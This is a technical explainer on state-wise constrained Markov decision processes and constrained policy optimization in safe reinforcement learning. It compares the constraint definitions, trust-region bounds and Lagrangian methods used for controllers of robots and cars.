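# State-wise constrained Markov decision processes and state-wise constrained policy optimization

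## Background: decision processes, costs and constrained policy search

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot or a car, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns costs to the agent's behavior and limits them. Usually the limit applies to the cost summed over a whole run and averaged over many runs. In a state-wise constrained Markov decision process (SCMDP), it applies to the cost at every step. State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO), an algorithm from 2023, trains neural networks under this stricter requirement. Both grew out of earlier work on summed costs and take most of their mathematics from it.

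Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 each time it drifts over a lane marking and a cost of 20 each time it hits another vehicle, and its designer sets a budget of 25 for the average cost per trip. A car that drifted thirty times on every trip would exceed the budget, but one that crashed once on every trip and otherwise drove perfectly would satisfy it. Raising the cost of a crash to 1,000 would make permitted crashes rarer but would not rule them out, because a crash on one trip in fifty adds an average of only 20 per trip.

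In theory, the designer can close the gap by assigning cost only to crashes and setting the budget to zero. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a bound of zero may leave the agent with poor reward. An algorithm that pushes an average toward zero also may not reach it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first survey of the area, give collision avoidance as their main example of a constraint that depends only on the current state. Their other example is a robot that may release a glass only once the glass is on a stable surface. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, still start from the same objection to budgets on total cost.

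### Decision processes and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, written $\pi(a|s)$. In the algorithms below, a neural network computes that distribution, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

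One run of the policy is an episode. It produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ with steps numbered from 0 to the horizon $H$, so an episode has $H+1$ steps. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The agent's objective is the expected return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^H r_H\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and the average runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces.

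In much of the theory, $H$ goes to infinity, and $\gamma$ must then be below 1 to keep the sum finite. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. For $\gamma = 0.995$, it is 200 steps.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. Their difference is the advantage function,

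$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. If braking at a certain junction leads to an expected return of 12 and the policy's average there is 10, braking has an advantage of 2. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is zero in every state.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function $C(s,a,s')$ and a budget $d$ added. The cost of one transition is its state-wise cost. The agent has to solve

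$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots+\gamma^H c_H\big]\le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the state-wise cost of step $t$.

A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to explain what follows. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. When there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves the problem exactly, and the best policy may have to randomize between actions to use the full budget. Linear programming can't handle a walking robot with dozens of continuous joint readings.

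Convenience explains much of the CMDP's popularity. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that the constraint has the same structure as the objective. One can therefore define or estimate the same quantities for cost as for reward: a cost value function $V_C^\pi$, a cost advantage $A_C^\pi$, and bounds on how either changes when the policy changes. There are no equivalent ready-made tools for a constraint on each separate step.

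### Measuring the distance between two policies

A learning agent collects data by running its current policy and then uses the data to choose a better one. The data describe the current policy's behavior, so they remain a fair guide only to policies that behave similarly, and "similarly" needs a definition. The total variation divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over a list of actions is

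$$D_{TV}(p\|q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any one event. It is easy to reason with in proofs. Algorithms more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is smooth and has a simple quadratic approximation near zero. It is not symmetric: swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

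$$D_{TV}(p\|q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\|q)}.$$

Suppose a state has two actions, and the old policy chooses each with probability 0.5 while the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation divergence between the policies is 0.1. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.0201, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation divergence by about 0.1003. The bound is close to the true value for small policy changes like this one.

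### Policy search in a trust region

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, rests on an identity for the difference in return between two policies. In its infinite-horizon form it reads

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_s\frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a),\qquad d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^tP(s_t=s\,|\,\pi).$$

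Here $d^\pi$ (with a superscript, unlike the budget $d$) is the discounted distribution over the states that a policy $\pi$ visits. The old policy's advantage function, averaged over the states the new policy $\pi'$ visits and the actions it takes there, exactly determines how much $\pi'$ improves on $\pi$. But $\pi'$ has not been run yet, so there are no samples from $d^{\pi'}$ with which to estimate this average.

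TRPO therefore replaces $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$, for which samples exist. This surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return. Schulman and colleagues proved that the true return is at least the surrogate minus $\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation divergence between the two policies in any state. With exact advantages, maximizing this lower bound at every iteration would never make the policy worse.

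The policy would also barely change, because the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 159,000 at $\gamma=0.995$. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence. They applied the limit to the average divergence over visited states rather than the largest, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$ form the trust region. In their experiments the average worked about as well as the maximum, but the theorem covers neither substitution, so in 2015 the practical version of TRPO was a heuristic based on the theorem.

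### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, carried the idea over to CMDPs and repaired part of the gap in the theory on the way. Their algorithm, CPO, depends on a bound that uses the average divergence over visited states, the quantity that TRPO actually limits. For costs it reads

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[g_C(s)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right],$$

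where $g_C(s)$ is the cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ averaged over the new policy's actions in state $s$, and $D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]$ compares the two policies' action choices there. The constant $\epsilon_C=\max_s|g_C(s)|$ is the largest shift in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The right-hand side is a surrogate bound: one can estimate its expectations from the current policy's data, and together they cap the cost of a policy nobody has run.

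The proof first replaces $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$ in the exact identity for costs, which introduces an error of at most $\epsilon_C$ times the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. It then bounds that difference by $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the average total variation divergence. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because changing an action in one state alters the probabilities of the next state, and this effect persists through the rest of the run, whose discounted length is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Combining the two bounds gives the second term in the bracket.

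To use the bound in a trust region, Achiam and colleagues still had to pass from total variation to KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality does this in each state. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, then does it for the average over states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]}.$$

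The factor $1-\gamma$ in the definition of $d^\pi$ matters here because Jensen's inequality applies to averages, whose weights add up to 1. Without the factor, the weights would add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For weights that add up to $Z$, the right-hand side needs an extra factor of $\sqrt{Z}$. Schulman and colleagues could use unnormalized visit counts because their theorem takes the largest divergence over all states and so never averages a square root. The same issue arises in state-wise methods that drop the discount, since plain visit counts over an episode add up to $H+1$.

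With the bound in hand, an update that is safe in theory is easy to write down. Choose the new policy so that the current cost, plus the estimated change, plus the divergence term, stays within $d$. If the first policy satisfies the budget and the estimates are exact, every later one does too. Achiam and colleagues judged the steps too small to be useful for discount factors close to 1, and CPO leaves the divergence term out. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it moves to the solution of

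$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{s.t.}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}[g_C(s)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $g_C$ now averages the cost advantage of $\pi_k$ over the actions of $\pi$, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence over states that $\pi_k$ visits. The price of the omission is a weaker guarantee:

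$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, which makes the worst-case excess over the budget about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. Two of their tasks had a budget of 10. To keep the worst case under 20 in those tasks, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below 0.002, while a single step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. The bound shows why a smaller trust region is safer, but it guarantees almost nothing useful about a particular robot. The phrase "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in the CPO paper's abstract is fair only if "near" is read loosely.

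The implemented algorithm makes further approximations, replacing the objective and the cost constraint with linear functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It solves this simplified problem, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region meets the simplified cost constraint, a recovery step reduces the cost and ignores the reward. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a different approach to safety, raises the resulting objection that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

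CPO nevertheless did well in its original tests. Simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost whenever they left a narrower safe zone. Under CPO, the cost settled close to the budget. Later work has kept CPO's overall design but changed its components. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO (Milosevic et al., 2025) builds the constraint into the divergence that defines the trust region and keeps a recovery step for unsafe policies.

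### The Lagrangian alternative

The main competitor to CPO replaces the constraint with a penalty. The agent maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. The multiplier is updated during training: $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda+\alpha(J_C(\pi)-d))$, with $\alpha$ a learning rate. It rises while the policy's cost is above the limit $d$ and falls while the cost is below it. This method is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm, but the multiplier lags behind the policy's behavior. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared the update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error, and they added terms for the present error and its rate of change to damp the resulting oscillation. The problem persists, and *Enhance the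 Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to address it.

The lag was clear in the CPO experiments. With a multiplier, the ant stayed roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, so the value does not depend on earlier ones. That comparison comes from the paper that introduced CPO, however, and *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many robots and tasks, reports the opposite ranking. Despite CPO's better theory, the Lagrangian methods were generally the safest there, and the CPO-based methods came second because they kept reward high but sacrificed safety, especially in high-dimensional tasks.

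### Safety after convergence and safety during training

Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots,\pi_n$. The main distinction in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is whether a constraint applies to all of these policies or only to the last. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, which is enough for an agent that learns in a simulator and is deployed afterwards. Safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy it, which is necessary for a robot arm that learns on a factory floor among people.

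Lagrangian methods are designed to give safety after convergence, and the intermediate policies may exceed the budget. CPO is designed to give safety during training and achieves it approximately, with the worst-case excess given above. Both use the CMDP's constraint, which limits the average total cost. The car that crashes once on every trip, at a cost of 20 against a budget of 25, could therefore count as "safe during training" from the first iteration to the last.

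Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced SCPO, that no method can guarantee that every policy used during training will stay within the limit at every step without prior knowledge of how the system responds to actions. An agent that does not initially know which maneuvers end in a collision may have to try one to find out.

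## What it means for a constraint to hold at every state

The SCMDP replaces the CMDP's budget for total cost with a limit on the cost of each step. When the policy or the environment is random, the cost of a step is random too, and "the cost stays under the limit" can mean several things. Researchers have used at least four definitions, two of them in the same paper. A policy can satisfy the weakest definition and still exceed the limit in every episode.

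As before, $c_t$ is the state-wise cost of step $t$. Let $w$ be the threshold and

$$c_{\max}=\max(c_0,c_1,\ldots,c_H)$$

the maximum cost of an episode, which varies from one episode to the next.

### Four definitions

The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues defines a policy as feasible for the SCMDP if every transition on the trajectories it produces costs at most $w$. All the costs of an episode are at most $w$ exactly when the largest one is, so the condition is

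$$P(c_{\max}\le w)=1.$$

This is the certain constraint. Zhang and colleagues still use "state-wise" in this sense in 2026, requiring $h(x_t)\le 0$ at every time step $t$, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ is positive in unsafe states. In their setting, the current state fully determines the action and the next state, so only the starting state is random and the definitions can differ only slightly.

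The paper that introduced SCPO, by the same group as the survey, also describes the SCMDP as imposing a "hard" constraint at every step. Its formula, however, takes an expectation. Read step by step, as the discussion around it implies, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le w\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

the per-step average constraint. SCPO itself works with a third condition, the expected-maximum constraint:

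$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le w.$$

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper on SCPO's successor ASCPO, went back to the certain constraint as the ideal. They judged it impractical because the maximum cost may have an unbounded distribution, and asked instead for a bound that holds with a chosen probability $p$:

$$P(c_{\max}\le w)\ge p.$$

With $p=1$ this probability constraint is the certain constraint again.

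These differences are easy to miss in the field's vocabulary. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), like the surveys, lists expected-cost, chance, state-wise and almost-sure constraints as separate kinds ("almost sure" means with probability 1). But each of the four definitions above is also a limit on an expectation, a chance constraint or an almost-sure constraint. The term "state-wise" specifies which cost a constraint limits, but not how reliably the limit must hold.

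### Which constraint implies which

The certain constraint implies the expected-maximum constraint, because a quantity that never exceeds $w$ cannot exceed it on average. The expected-maximum constraint implies the per-step average constraint, because $c_t\le c_{\max}$ on every trajectory and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le w\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Neither argument needs the costs to be non-negative.

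Neither implication can be reversed. Consider a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at one step out of ten, chosen uniformly at random, and no cost at the other nine. Each step has an expected cost of 0.1, so the policy satisfies the per-step average constraint with $w=0.1$. Yet every episode contains a cost of 1, ten times the threshold, and the expected maximum cost is 1. For non-negative costs, the largest cost of an episode is at most the sum of all of them, so

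$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le(H+1)\max_t\mathbb{E}[c_t].$$

The gap is therefore at most a factor of ten for ten steps, but it can reach a factor of 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

A second policy incurs a cost of 100 at one step in 1% of its episodes and no cost otherwise. Its expected maximum cost is 1, so it satisfies the expected-maximum constraint with $w=1$, even though the cost in those episodes reaches 100 times the threshold.

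| Constraint | Cost 1 at one random step of ten, $w=0.1$ | Cost 100 in 1% of episodes, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | fails | fails |
| Probability, $p=0.99$ | fails (0% of episodes comply) | holds (99% comply) |
| Expected maximum | fails (1) | holds (1) |
| Per-step average | holds (0.1) | holds (at most 1) |

The second example matters for the car from the background section, which incurs a cost of 1 for drifting and 20 for a crash. Its designer might set $w=1$ to tolerate drifting and forbid crashes, and the certain constraint has this effect. The expected-maximum constraint would let a car that never drifts crash on one trip in twenty, because its expected maximum is then 1, the same as that of a car that drifts on every trip. The objection to the CMDP's budget therefore also applies to the expected maximum.

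Zhao and colleagues write in the SCPO paper that the per-step problem "can be rewritten" with the expected maximum, and they describe limiting the maximum violation as equivalent to enforcing state-wise safety. The two are equivalent within one trajectory but not after averaging, because the mean of a maximum is generally larger than the largest of the means. Any policy that meets SCPO's constraint therefore also meets their per-step formula, though SCPO may reject policies that the formula accepts and that earn more reward. SCPO's constraint is weaker than one that must hold with certainty, because a policy can meet it and still exceed the limit on some trajectories. The paper's abstract accurately promises satisfaction "in expectation", but its introduction says that state-wise constraints demand "full compliance at each time step", which SCPO's constraint does not require.

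### From an average to a probability

For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality connects the expected maximum to the probability of a large violation. It states that $P(c_{\max}\ge x)\le\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]/x$ for any $x>0$. If the expected maximum is at most $w$, then

$$P(c_{\max}\ge kw)\le\frac1k.$$

If costs are nonnegative and the expected maximum cost in an episode is at most $w$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the maximum reaches $kw$ by $1/k$. At most 10% of episodes can therefore contain a cost of $10w$ or more. For $k=1$ the bound is 1 and gives no information, and the constraint itself barely limits how often a policy exceeds $w$. For example, with $w=1$, a policy whose maximum cost is 1.01 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an expected maximum of 0.9999, so it satisfies the constraint even though it exceeds the threshold in almost every episode.

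A designer who wants compliance with probability $p$ can tighten the limit to $\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le(1-p)w$, since Markov's inequality then gives $P(c_{\max}>w)\le1-p$. For 99% compliance, the limit on the average is a hundredth of $w$. This method is crude because it also rejects a policy whose cost is always $w/2$, even though that policy never exceeds the threshold.

In the other direction, the probability constraint ignores the size of the violations it tolerates. Raise the cost in the second example from 100 to 1,000,000, and the policy still complies in 99% of episodes while its expected maximum cost jumps to 10,000. If no cost can exceed some known $\bar c\ge w$, the probability constraint does imply

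$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le pw+(1-p)\bar c,$$

but without such a cap neither constraint implies the other. In the ASCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues concede the point about their earlier algorithm: SCPO ignores the variance of violations, so with long-tailed violations a policy may break the limit at a non-trivial rate.

### Joint chance constraints

The gap between averages and probabilities closes when a step costs 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The maximum cost is then 1 in every episode that contains a violation and 0 in every other, so its mean is the probability of at least one violation. Limiting the expected maximum to $\xi$ is the same as requiring

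$$P(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)\le\xi,$$

where $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of unsafe states. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint, because the probability refers to the episode as a whole. A separate chance constraint for each step is much weaker. The policy with one violation at a random step out of ten is unsafe with probability 10% at each step and with probability 100% over the episode.

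Wachi and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly and that most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. The usual approximation counts the unsafe steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)\le\sum_{t=0}^{H}P(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})=\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

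Any policy that stays within a budget of $\xi$ in an undiscounted CMDP with this 0/1 cost therefore also satisfies the joint chance constraint. The converse is false, since a policy that spends thirty steps in unsafe states in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected 0.3 unsafe steps per episode.

The discount can ruin the approximation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory covers the chance constraint directly, but in their experiments a discounted count with a modified cost worked better. They therefore worked out what the discount costs in safety. Suppose the designer wants a violation probability of at most $\delta$ and limits the discounted count of unsafe steps to the matching fraction $\frac{\delta}{H+1}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t$.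 The violation probability is then at most $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{-t}.$$

Without a discount, $\kappa=1$ and the guarantee is exact. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps, $\kappa$ is about 1.7, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of 1.7%. At the same discount over 1,000 steps, $\kappa$ is about 2,300 and the bound on the probability is far above 1, because late violations hardly count toward the discounted sum. Dividing the budget by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee, as Mestres and colleagues point out, but makes the constraint more conservative.

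### The relation to a budget on the total

Every policy that is feasible for the SCMDP is also feasible for a suitable CMDP, and even the weakest definition suffices to show it. If $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le w$ at every step, then

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le w\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t=w\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

All these policies are feasible in a CMDP whose budget $d$ equals the right-hand side. The certain and expected-maximum constraints each imply the per-step constraint, so the result also applies to policies that satisfy either of them. The probability constraint with $p<1$ does not imply the per-step constraint, because costs in the remaining episodes may be arbitrarily large.

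For $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the budget $d$ is almost exactly $100w$. A CMDP with this budget is a very loose substitute for the SCMDP because it also allows policies that use the whole budget in one step. Such a policy may incur a cost of $100w$ at the first step of every episode, or about 2.3 million times $w$ at the last step, where the discount weight is only about 0.00004.

When costs are non-negative and every limit is zero, the certain, expected-maximum and per-step constraints and the CMDP all allow exactly the same policies, namely those that, with probability 1, never incur a cost. This is because a non-negative random quantity with mean zero equals zero with probability 1. If $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le0$ for every $t$, then the cost is zero at every step with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to $\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]\le0$, and to $J_C(\pi)\le0$ as long as $\gamma>0$, because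 each step then has a positive weight in the sum. The probability constraint allows the same policies only if the tolerated probability of violation, $1-p$, is also zero.

The coincidence extends to positive thresholds if the cost $C$ is replaced by its excess over the threshold, $\max(C-w,0)$. A policy satisfies the constraint on $C$ with certainty exactly when its expected total excess is zero. Every SCMDP in the sense of the 2023 survey is therefore also a CMDP, with a different cost function and a budget of zero. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the related observation that avoiding dangerous states, with a 0/1 cost and a budget of zero, is a special case both of constraints on an expectation and of the stricter constraints they study.

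Zhao and colleagues motivated SCPO by stating that algorithms for CMDPs "do not consider state-wise constraints". That is fair for a CMDP with a positive budget, but a CMDP with a budget of zero can express such constraints. When every method in a comparison has a limit of zero, they all face the same problem, and a difference in their results reflects how the algorithms search for a solution.

Such differences are likely for two reasons. When $d=0$ and costs are non-negative, the cost is never below the budget, so the multiplier of a Lagrangian method can never fall. A penalty that grows too large early in training therefore stays too large. Many theoretical results for CMDPs also assume a Slater condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the budget, and no policy has a cost strictly below zero.

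Algorithms that do not reach zero violations have reduced different quantities, either the expected total cost or the expected maximum cost. With 0/1 costs, suppose one policy commits one violation in every episode, and another commits thirty violations in one episode out of thirty and none in the others. The expected total is 1 for both, but the expected maximum is 1 for the first and 1/30 for the second. The expected maximum is also 1 for a policy that violates the constraint at every step of every episode, because further violations of the same size do not raise the maximum.

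### Certain limits on the total

An almost-sure cumulative constraint still limits the sum of the costs, but it requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the budget with probability 1 rather than in expectation. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this constraint for a damage signal that is 0 or 1 at each step, with at most $\Delta$ units of damage allowed per episode.

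The main example has a single state in which the agent can act, and two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. If total damage may not exceed $\Delta$, the best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. No policy that depends only on the current state can do this, because the state is the same each time. If such a policy goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes go left more than $\Delta$ times, so the only feasible one goes right immediately and earns nothing.

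In the same example, the best memoryless policy for a CMDP with a budget of $c$ on the expected damage goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step, which gives an expected damage of exactly $c$. For $c=5$, the probability is 5/6, and the damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and 20 in about 2%. With $\Delta=5$, the policy that counts its moves earns the same average reward of 5, and its damage is 5 every time. The stricter constraint therefore doesn't reduce the reward in this example if the agent has a memory.

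The memory can be a single number. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget $K_t$ to the state, which starts at $\Delta$ and falls by one with each unit of damage. Staying within the budget is then equivalent to never suffering damage when $K_t=0$. This turns a limit on total damage into a constraint that must hold with certainty at each step in the enlarged state space. To show that the enlarged problem needs no further memory, they replace "no step ever goes over budget" with the equivalent condition "the expected number of such steps is zero" and apply a known theorem about CMDPs.

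Certain constraints depend only on which transitions are possible, whereas constraints on an expectation also depend on how probable they are. The smallest budget $k_*(s,a)$ that makes action $a$ safe in state $s$ satisfies

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[\text{damage}(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the damage term is 1 if the transition can cause damage. The maximum runs over every next state with a positive probability, however small. To learn $k_*$, an agent has to observe each possible transition once but need not estimate its frequency. If no possible transition has a probability below $\mu$, then $\frac1\mu\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$ samples of each state–action pair suffice with probability $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$ that is about 1,430 samples per pair. The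 result assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state, including the harmful ones, so it suits a simulator better than a real robot.

McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint is stricter still, requiring the running total to stay within the budget after every step with probability 1. If costs are non-negative, this adds nothing to a limit on the final total, because the running total never falls. It matters when costs can be negative. For example, if a car's cost is the fuel it burns and refueling is a negative cost, the car must not run out of fuel mid-trip, even if refueling later would bring the total back within budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that optimal policies for expectation or chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by arbitrarily large amounts. Lowering the budget to compensate can make the resulting policy's reward arbitrarily bad.

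They also prove that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. This is true even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem can be written in that form. At each step the agent either takes an item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the costs need only a few digits of precision, or if small overruns of the budget are acceptable.

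Stricter constraints are not always harder to solve, however. With few states and known transitions, a state-wise constraint that must hold with certainty is easy to handle, as is an ordinary CMDP. One deletes every action that could lead to a violation or to a state with no safe action left, repeats this until nothing changes, and solves the remaining MDP without constraints. Guaranteeing a limit on the total over an episode is hard, because the agent has to plan how to use its allowance along the way.

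### Generalized safe exploration

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single formulation for several of these constraints. Their generalized safe exploration (GSE) problem requires

$$P(c_t\le b_t)=1\quad\text{for every step }t,$$

during training as well as afterwards. The threshold $b_t$ may change from step to step, like the speed limit along a road, and the agent learns its value only at step $t$. With a constant threshold this is the certain constraint, which the literature also calls an instantaneous constraint.

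The problem cannot always be solved without further assumptions. If the threshold is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5, the agent cannot satisfy the constraint. Wachi and colleagues therefore assume that the optimal policy stays below the thresholds by some margin, and that the agent can call an emergency stop that returns it to the start. They also assume that the agent can bound the error of its cost estimates with high probability.

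Their central theorem states that three common problems can be transformed into the GSE problem: instantaneous constraints, almost-sure cumulative constraints, and a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The first case is immediate, with $b_t=w$. For the second, let $\eta_t$ be the remaining budget, adjusted for the discount:

$$\eta_0=d,\qquad\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

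With non-negative costs, the discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step, so setting $b_t=\eta_t$ gives the GSE problem. The agent can compute $\eta_t$ from the costs it has already incurred. $\eta_t$ extends Castellano and colleagues' remaining budget to discounted costs of any size.

The third reduction is much weaker. Its proof defines the cost of step $t$ as the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that step, and the threshold as the budget left after subtracting the expected earlier visits. Both quantities depend on the policy. The resulting inequality restates the original constraint correctly, but it compares two averages, and an agent partway through an episode cannot determine either one from what it has observed. The paper also places ordinary CMDPs with an expected total cost outside the GSE formulation. A limit on the expected number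 of unsafe visits defines such a CMDP, with a 0/1 cost, so if the third reduction counted as a transformation, the same method would bring every other CMDP into the formulation too.

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues uses this device to argue that any CMDP can be transformed into a problem with a per-step average constraint, the category in which it also places SCPO. The threshold for step $t$ is the expected remaining budget, which again depends on the policy. The claim is false if the thresholds are fixed in advance, as they are in the survey's own definition of the per-step problem. Suppose an episode has two steps, the agent passes through two different states, and in each it chooses between an action with cost 0 and an action with cost 1. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the probabilities that it chooses the action with cost 1 in the first and second states. In a CMDP with a budget of 1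 and a positive discount factor, the policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ satisfy the constraint, but $(1,1)$ violates it. Per-step constraints limit $x_0$ and $x_1$ separately, whatever the costs and thresholds, so if the first two policies satisfy them, the third must too.

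## Rewriting the maximum cost as a sum

For each cost limit, CPO must estimate the expected cost and how it changes with the policy. If every step of an episode has its own limit on expected cost, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 such estimates, and each update has to satisfy all 1,000 limits at once. SCPO avoids this by limiting only the expected maximum cost. Because the theory behind CPO applies to sums, not maximums, the maximum Markov decision process (MMDP) adds one number to the state so that the maximum can be written as a sum.

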